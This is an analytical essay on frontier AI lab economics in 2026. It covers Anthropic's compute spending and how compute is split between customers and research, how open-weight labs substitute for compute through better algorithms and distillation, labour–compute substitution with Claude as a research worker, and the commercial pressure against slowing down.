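Anthropic could settle most of the argument with three figures it already has. The first is the price it pays for short-term compute compared with its long contracts. The second is the compute it devotes to customers, measured in chips or gigawatts instead of dollars, because a fall in revenue per dollar of compute may not reflect weak demand if the new chips went to research. The third is how often it turns requests away at peak hours, excluding the limits on cheap subscriptions, which it might keep even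 with compute to spare. If refusals fell during the autumn while chips for customers sat idle, demand had become the limit. If refusals stayed high and every chip was busy, demand was not yet the limit.

The fourth-quarter accounts will help even without those figures. A run rate of $80 billion implies about $20 billion of revenue for the quarter if sales held steady from October. If Anthropic reports $22 billion on a compute bill of $11 billion, v would be back at 2, and expensive chips would have been the main problem in the third quarter. If it reports $20 billion on $13 billion of compute, v would have fallen to about 1.5 just as chips were getting cheaper. Unless research had taken the extra compute, Anthropic would most likely have bought more compute than its customers wanted.

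## How a lab divides compute between customers and research

A lab that is short of chips has to decide every day how much of their time goes to serving paying customers and how much to developing the next model. Anthropic reports a single figure for compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the third quarter's extra spending went to research.

A lab can't quickly change its total compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its leased planes whether or not it fills them. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Unlike an airline, though, a lab can use spare capacity to improve its product, by lending idle chips to its researchers and taking them back when customers return. When a lab misjudges customer demand, much of the error therefore becomes extra or lost compute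 for research.

### What the last hour is worth

A lab gets the most from its chips when the last hour of chip time it gives to customers is worth as much as the last hour it gives to research. Otherwise it would gain by moving an hour from one to the other. Suppose a lab has six blocks of compute, and each additional block it gives to either use is worth the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

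| Block | Customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |
| Fifth | 2 | 4 |

The lab does best with three blocks for customers and three for research. If demand then rises and each block sold to customers brings in 3 more, a fourth customer block is worth 7, and the lab should take it from research, where the third block is worth only 6. But if the lab could rent a seventh block for less than 6, it would rent one and restore research to three blocks. Rising customer demand therefore reduces research compute only while extra compute is unavailable or too expensive.

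A lab can estimate the return on compute used to serve customers fairly easily, because sales appear in its accounts within weeks. Estimating the return on research compute is mostly guesswork, because many experiments fail, and a successful one may bring in revenue only through a model that comes out a year later, by which time a rival may have released something better.

The value of research also depends on future sales. A discovery that cuts the compute needed for each answer by 5 percent saves $250 million a quarter at a lab that spends $5 billion a quarter serving customers, and $500 million at one that spends $10 billion. A lab that triples its compute every year and always splits it evenly between customers and research will have three chips serving customers next year for each chip doing research now. If it stopped growing, it would have only one, and the same research budget would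 be much harder to justify.

Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented characters, had trouble with this choice. Noam Shazeer, the transformer co-inventor who had wanted to build giant models at Google, was aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Character.AI, said the best researchers want to put everything into that goal but need revenue from a product to pay for their GPUs. She thought this was the real strain on the company before it licensed its technology to Google in August 2024. Her interviewer's simpler explanation was that Shazeer wanted to go back to Google. Wang said OpenAI was already feeling the same tension, and that Anthropic might soon.

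### The splits on record

The best figures for Anthropic come from press reports about 2025. The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. It also reported a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost

$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, the same as the cloud bill in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That total also fits Anthropic's later filing. Compute cost the company $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. It cost $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

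OpenAI's cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI found a roughly even split between research and customers. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs, had to publish their costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

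| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's serving figure for 2024 is its cloud bill minus the part spent on research, so an error in either number would change it a lot. The figures for the Chinese labs are more reliable, but their high research shares are weak evidence of their priorities. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, so it had few customers to serve, and its investors paid for the research.

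Nobody has published a comparable dollar split for 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens it processes, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted capacity it uses. Sacra warns that the compute line in the accounts doesn't give a gross margin either.

It does allow a rough calculation. If serving margin means the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers, then

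compute for research = total compute − revenue × (1 − serving margin)

The table applies this to Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars. "Research" here includes idle chips and anything else that doesn't serve customers.

| Serving margin | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | Impossible | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
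| 80% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

In the second quarter the margin must have been at least 52 percent, because otherwise serving customers would have cost more than the whole compute bill. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated 44 percent, but that figure also subtracts other direct costs, such as the cut that cloud companies take when they sell Claude, which was about 8 percent of revenue in 2025. If the cut was still 8 percent, a 44 percent margin would mean that research got almost no compute, so PitchBook's estimate was probably too low.

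### Most research compute never reaches a product

A lab uses its R&D compute for much more than the training runs that produce its released models. Before a big run, researchers test ideas on small models, generate training data and build models that are never released. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final runs with total spending on R&D compute.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Final runs' share |
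|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for the Chinese labs come from their accounts, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu divided the number of operations in each run by the speed the chips probably achieved, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40 percent of its final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out MiniMax's video models cuts its share to about 12 percent. Epoch AI gives almost the same R&D total for MiniMax over nine months as Denain and Wu give over twelve, so one of the periods must be wrong. If the nine months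 are right, the true share is below 22.6 percent.

Final runs would take a larger share of compute if it were measured in operations instead of dollars. Engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final run, while chips used for experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Even so, the finding helps explain why labs cut research when they are short of chips. Stopping a final run halfway delays a product, but a lab can postpone hundreds of small experiments without any customer noticing. The finding also helps explain why research is hard to value, since rivals get some of the benefit. Once a frontier lab has found what works, others can skip the failed experiments. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu expected labs that follow others to spend more of their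 R&D compute on final runs, which was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

### Sixty trillion tokens

The cost of training and serving a model follows from two rules of thumb. To process a token, a model uses each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens processed for customers,

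training = 6 × N × D operations

serving = 2 × N × T operations

Serving and training use equal amounts of compute when T is three times D. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, whatever its size, reaches that point after processing 60 trillion tokens for customers. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used. The rules ignore the extra work of handling very long documents.

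At an average price of $5 per million tokens, 60 trillion tokens bring in $300 million, which a popular model could earn within weeks. Serving matches the final training run in cost even sooner than in operations, because chips run further below their top speed when they generate text for customers. If they reach 40 percent of that speed in training but only 10 percent in serving, the costs are equal after 15 trillion tokens. But the final run is only part of the work of building a model. If it accounted for a tenth of all R&D operations, serving would not match the whole research effort until about 600 trillion tokens, or $3 billion of sales.

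If a lab expects heavy use, it does better to train a smaller model for longer. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens performs as well as one with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train, but half as much to serve each token. The table gives the total operations for training and serving each model, in trillions of trillions.

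| Tokens served | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 |
| 30 trillion | 12 | 12 |
| 100 trillion | 26 | 19 |
| 300 trillion | 66 | 39 |

Beyond 30 trillion tokens, the smaller model uses less compute overall. A lab that expects many customers should therefore put more compute into training now to free chips later. However, it has to guess how popular the model will be before training it. Good training text is also finite, and a small model may never match a large one on the hardest tasks.

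### When training is mostly inference

The rules above describe pre-training, where the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the attempts it trains on, and for this the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes another 6N, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the operations. It accounts for much more of the time, because chips are so much less efficient at writing. If they manage 5 percent of their top speed while writing and 40 percent while learning, the time for each token is proportional to

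2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for writing

6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 for learning

and writing takes 73 percent of the total. If the lab also throws away half of the attempts because every attempt at the same task passed, or every one failed, writing takes 84 percent. These speeds are only illustrative, but Denain and Wu also assume that chips achieve less in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, since it relies so heavily on inference.

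The line between customers and research therefore depends partly on definitions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish how they divide their compute. They would count both reinforcement learning attempts and staff use of coding agents as internal inference. Customer sessions that later become training data would get their own label, because the same hour on a chip has served a customer and supplied research, as in Cursor's live training of Composer.

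According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That growth will have to slow down, since at that rate use would increase more than 4,000-fold in a year. But because staff use inference too, a lab that counted all inference as "serving" would already be overstating how much compute its customers get.

### Moving chips from one use to the other

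The least disruptive way to shift capacity between customers and research is by time of day. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips for customers at the busiest hour but only 70,000 on average. If it owns enough for the peak, an average of 30,000 are left for research. This spare capacity suits reinforcement learning attempts, data generation and small experiments, which can stop in the morning and resume at night. It doesn't suit a big pre-training run, which needs thousands of linked chips for weeks without a break. Anthropic already schedules training around its peak hours.

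Usage limits free up chips when demand peaks. A lab loses no revenue at first by capping flat-rate subscribers, who have already paid, but it immediately loses a sale by turning away a customer who pays by the token. Subscribers are therefore the obvious customers to cap, as Anthropic did in spring, even though their sessions are often the ones it is allowed to train on.

A lab can also send easy requests to a smaller model. If half of all requests go to a model that needs a fifth of the compute, serving takes

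0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

of what it did before, and the other 40 percent is free for research or for more customers. The saving is worthwhile only if the lab can tell which requests are easy. A programmer who gets a bad answer may ask again, which uses more compute, or try a rival's model.

When none of this is enough, the lab can delay research. This is tempting because it raises sales this quarter, and the harm doesn't appear until a later model.

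Moving chips back from customers to research can be harder. Epoch AI notes that when a lab's models run on a cloud company's platform, the lab may not control the chips and so can't give them to its researchers. Such platforms accounted for about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute and roughly 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in 2025. Strauss and O'Reilly put the cloud marketplaces' share of its revenue at more than 40 percent in 2026. If the two revenue measures are comparable, more of Anthropic's compute is now unavailable to its researchers.

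Customers may soon want even more of the chips. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. But servers went unsold in late November, which suggests that supply had caught up for the moment, at least at the prices sellers were asking.

### Selling the research chips

Defenders of the labs sometimes argue that a lab could become profitable whenever it liked by moving research compute to customers. For Anthropic this was probably true in the third quarter of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $567 million. At a serving margin of 70 percent, each dollar of serving compute brings in $3.33. The company had already paid for its research chips, so it could have broken even by moving

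$567 million ÷ 3.33 ≈ $170 million

of compute, less than 4 percent of what research had. New customers might have brought in less than existing ones. If each dollar of compute had earned only $1.26, the rate at which revenue rose with total compute that quarter, Anthropic would have had to move $450 million, or about 9 percent. Either amount seems manageable for a lab with customers waiting.

The argument doesn't work for OpenAI in 2025. It spent about $8.2 billion on serving customers and had $13.1 billion of revenue, or $1.60 of revenue for each dollar spent serving them. Moving all of its research compute to customers would have brought in another $13.1 billion at best, well short of its audited operating loss of $20.9 billion. Even if the true loss was only $8 billion, to break even it would have had to move about 60 percent of its research compute and find paying customers for all of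 it.

A lab that did this would also depend on its existing models, which rivals can overtake within months, as arguably happened to GPT-5. Mowshowitz thinks something similar had already happened to Anthropic, and attributes its slower third quarter largely to people preferring OpenAI's models. If so, a shortage of chips can't explain the whole slowdown. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving themselves. A company that wants investors to pay for research has good reason to stress this, but Anthropic would be taking a large risk if it acted as though the claim were false.

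Even a short delay to new models could cancel the gain from moving compute to customers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was growing by about $5 billion a month in the autumn. If all of that growth came from better models, falling one month behind would cost about $5 billion in revenue over the following year. Moving $1 billion of research compute to customers would earn $3.3 billion at the average rate, so by this rough calculation it would pay only if it delayed new models by less than about 20 days. The limit would be somewhat longer if, as is surely the case, some of the growth came from customers who were still learning to use existing models.

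### Signs of crowding out

The share of a lab's compute that goes to research is a poor sign of whether sales are crowding out research. OpenAI's research share fell from about 74 percent to 50 percent between 2024 and 2025 because customers took most of the new chips, yet its spending on R&D compute rose by more than half. OpenAI was losing money, so investors rather than sales paid for that increase.

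Anthropic's figures are consistent with customers crowding out research in spring 2026, when its chips were scarcest. If its serving margin was the same in the first and second quarters, and no higher than about 70 percent, research compute barely grew or shrank while revenue more than doubled. A rising margin or SpaceX's discount on new capacity could have hidden some growth in research compute. By the third quarter, if the margin was at least 60 percent, research had at least $3.1 billion of compute, three times its quarterly average in 2025. Operations also brought in cash that quarter, so sales were by then paying for the research.

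Regular figures in chip-hours would be better than dollar figures for telling whether sales crowd out research or pay for it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but one snapshot can't show what happens when demand jumps. Dean and Larsen want a disclosure every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, that lists idle chips separately. If research hours fell whenever customer demand jumped, and stayed low after new chips arrived, sales would be crowding out research. If research hours instead recovered and then passed their old level without new money from investors, sales would be paying for research.

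## What can stand in for compute

Some labs build good models with far less compute than the leaders have, so they are the best place to look for substitutes. Most of them are Chinese, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

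If nothing could replace compute, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be well behind, but it would not have to fall further behind every year. If both labs quadruple their compute each year and use the same methods, the follower stays behind by the same amount of time. That delay grows only if the leader's compute grows faster or the leader gains some other advantage that the follower can't match.

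### Three months behind, or nine

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a proprietary model first reaching a given score and each major open-weight model that matched it being released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest delay. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

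| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
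| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The answer also depends on when the gap between open and closed models is measured. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) reported that it was 12 points before Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October. At launch, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points because the leaders had released new models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

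An average over many releases is therefore a better guide. Epoch AI's earlier average gap was three months and 7 index points, and its newer one is four months and 8 points, which is a slight widening at most.

Eight points is less than a tenfold shortage of compute should produce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that a model's score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points whenever its training compute multiplies by 2.7 (the number *e*). A lab with a tenth of the compute, and no other disadvantage, should therefore trail by

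6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points

At the leaders' pace of 8 points in four months, that would be a lag of seven and a half months. The measured gap of 8 points corresponds to a shortage of only

e<sup>8 ÷ 6.5</sup> ≈ 3.4 times

The best open-weight models perform as though their makers had about a third of the leaders' compute, which suggests that something other than compute makes up for a factor of three.

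This calculation is rough and may make the followers look better than they are. The tenfold figure is for MiniMax and Z.ai, but the best open-weight model comes from Moonshot, which could have much more compute. On private benchmarks the lag was eight to ten months, about as long as expected from a tenfold shortage of compute, so some of the catching up may just be good performance on familiar tests. Leading labs also have unreleased models. However, Raschka's comparison leaves out closed-weight Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and one of those could be closer to the frontier.

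### Better methods

The most obvious substitute for compute is a better algorithm. Researchers define algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast it improves. One estimate for pre-training is a threefold gain each year, so the same result takes a third of the compute a year later. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

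If better methods triple what a lab can do with its compute each year, the lab could make up a tenfold shortage of compute in about two years, or in one year if the yearly improvement is tenfold. But the leaders improve their methods too, so a follower narrows the gap only by improving faster.

A shortage of chips gives a lab a reason to look for methods that need less compute. Epoch AI cites the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks on unusual ideas, because a failed run wastes less compute.

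But the leaders can run more experiments, and some methods work better at large scale. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pre-training efficiency rises by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier models. At those rates, three years of progress would be equivalent to 3.4 times as much compute for a small lab and almost 16 times as much for a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the transformer as an example of a method that works better at scale, since it brings large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute. The paper also warns that past estimates may credit algorithms with progress that depended on having more chips.

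### Borrowed ideas and hired staff

Followers can also copy what a leader has shown to work, and sometimes knowing that it is possible is enough. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months.

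Copying still takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, about as long as Kimi's entire lag in December. Followers also still need to run experiments, which Denain and Wu found take up most of the R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai.

Hiring is a quicker way to get unpublished ideas. A researcher who changes labs can tell the new employer which approaches failed, so it doesn't have to use compute to test them. But leading labs can usually pay more. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers leave for smaller labs, but people and ideas also move toward the labs with the most compute, so hiring seems unlikely to close a tenfold compute gap.

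### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation helps a follower more. The follower sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It doesn't need to discover how to solve the problems because the stronger model has already solved them.

The data for distillation are cheap. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million, about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

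DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, and the results give some idea of how much of R1's ability carries over to a smaller model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
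| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model almost as large as its teacher keeps most of the teacher's ability, while a very small one loses more than half. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of work, distillation reduces the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. That alone would be enough to explain the missing factor of three. The evidence is thin, though, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

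Leading labs can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private. She reports that Chinese labs released no major flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and many observers took this as proof that the labs had depended on Claude. She regards Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released afterwards, as a counterexample, and Moonshot had already credited its previous model, K3, to its own changes in architecture. But Moonshot would be unlikely to admit to distillation, and a lab could have collected its data before the defences went up. If the defences work and distillation matters as much as Epoch AI thinks, the lag should grow during 2027.

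Distillation and copying help a lab approach the frontier but not pass it. A leading lab distils its own large models into small ones that take less compute to serve, which frees chips for other uses, but it has no stronger model to learn from. Better algorithms and good researchers can help any lab, including the leader. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users.

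### Ten times the researchers, with the same chips

A leading lab that runs short of chips therefore has to rely on its own research. Whether more researchers could make up for the missing chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1. Then

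research output = (½ × compute<sup>r</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>, where r = 1 − 1/σ

Now the lab gets ten times the labour and no more compute. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is

1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

If σ is 2, r is ½ and output is

(½ + ½ × √10)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.3

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
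| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is below 1, output reaches a ceiling however many researchers the lab adds, while above 1 it keeps rising. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument by Epoch AI that used an estimate of about 0.7 from manufacturing, because nobody had a good one for AI research.

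In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. They gathered data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can easily replace people with chips should buy many more chips per researcher, and the size of that response gives σ. They got 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

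They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and counted how many of these a lab could run instead of measuring raw compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

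A hypothetical example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls by 90 percent, the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger, and a lab spends a growing share of its budget on compute. A full-size experiment now costs 100 times more. If the relevant input is raw compute, the lab has shifted its spending toward something that became cheaper, as one would expect of substitutes. If the relevant input is full-size experiments, the lab is spending more on something that became more expensive, presumably because it can't do without them.

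The data can't settle the question. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the estimate of −0.10 depends on how staff numbers changed. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. In September 2026, Whitfill, Wu and Cunningham called the results inconclusive, and their list of existing evidence contained no newer estimate.

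### Claude as a researcher

The question matters more now that a lab can get research labour without hiring anyone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

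Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, tried to convert lines of code into research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and nothing else they do has become faster, eight times the code makes them

8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times

as productive. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, as an older METR experiment roughly suggests, the figure drops to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Research as a whole speeds up less, because compute hasn't grown along with the labour. Kwa borrows a formula in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and σ is 1, so that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by

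2.8<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.8 times

Anthropic's own assessment in April was that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

Using a broader measure, Anthropic reported in September that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was rated fully autonomous, and "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

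A model may rate the work of similar models too highly, and this sample would be more convincing if outside researchers had graded part of it. But that bias alone can't explain the rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months, unless the grading became much more lenient over that time.

The evidence that Claude can choose what to work on is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. The test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general.

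In another trial, Claude agents working on the open problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one recovered 97 percent of the possible improvement, while two people recovered 23 percent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-size models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reported that the gains were more in carrying out engineering work than in research judgement. METR (2026) cautions that many benchmarks differ from frontier research, so an agent that does well on textbook problems may still be unable to improve a highly optimised system.

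If research tasks depend on each other, poor judgement will hold back the rest of the work however fast Claude writes code. A lab that tested ten times as many ideas, most of them bad, could use up its computing time without learning much more.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how good AI researchers would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. Each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff, in a March poll, said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and even if that is true, the gain per point was only

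4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1 ≈ 9 percent

So the models aren't yet useful enough to replace growth in compute. But this is an average since early 2025, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first.

### Why cheap research makes chips scarcer

Coding agents themselves need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.3 to 30 percent, for example, the share left for everything else fell from 99.7 to 70 percent.

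Labs accept this because agents cost much less than people. The project on weak supervisors spent about $18,000 on compute for 800 hours of agents' work, or $22.50 an hour. A researcher who earns $350,000 for 2,000 hours costs $175 an hour. When ideas and code become that cheap, a lab can propose far more experiments than it has chips to run.

The worked case shows how much this raises the value of a chip. With ten times the labour, the research gained from one more unit of compute goes up by

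1.8<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3.3 times if σ is 0.5

4.3<sup>½</sup> ≈ 2.1 times if σ is 2

Cheap labour thus makes a lab want more chips even when labour is a good substitute for them. But the value of adding more labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 2, another researcher contributes about two-thirds as much as before. At σ = 0.5, another researcher contributes only 3 percent as much as before, and the lab should spend nearly all its extra money on compute.

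### An experiment with ten times the agents

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper than using people. Asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

The survey is unlikely to settle much. In the worked case, doubling the labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. Increasing the labour tenfold multiplies output by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2, a difference that would be easy to notice. A lab could test this by giving some teams ten times as many agents while holding the chips for their experiments fixed, though it could not hire ten times as many researchers for a trial.

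The lab would have to judge the results on a full-size model. Research labour can replace a good deal of compute if the teams with more agents find several times as many improvements and those improvements still work at full size, but not if the teams find many tricks that work only on small models or a lack of chips holds up most of their experiments.

The followers' lag could give outsiders some evidence of how easily research labour replaces compute. The leaders have the best AI systems for doing research and can keep them private. If research labour replaces compute easily, this should let the leaders pull away from Moonshot and the others even while the ratio of their compute to the followers' stays the same. Stronger defences against distillation would also widen the gap, so the most informative case would be a follower that had never relied on distillation and fell behind anyway.

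## Whether a lab with large commitments can slow down

If AI research agents do widen the leading labs' advantage, those labs will also be the first to build models that may be unsafe to release. Holding such a model back costs money. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months to September 2027 whether or not it has a new model to sell, and most of its revenue comes from customers who can leave at any time.

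Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) says that a lab that slows down alone could lose customers, researchers and influence over safety standards. Long leases and debt add to the pressure to move quickly, because a slowdown would disrupt the plans of lenders and chip suppliers as well as the lab's own.

Anthropic showed signs of commercial pressure in September 2026. Days after Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This doesn't show that Anthropic cut any safety tests. It also doesn't show that compute bills prompted the plan, since a strong rival and an approaching share sale would have been reason enough.

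The labs' defenders can reply that the companies can keep selling existing models during a delay, that some contracts have exit clauses, and that no lab would fall behind the others if a rule bound them all.

### Ninety days without a new model

Anthropic's compute payments average $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. If other cash costs stay at 46 cents per dollar of compute, the company needs about $103 billion over the year to cover both.

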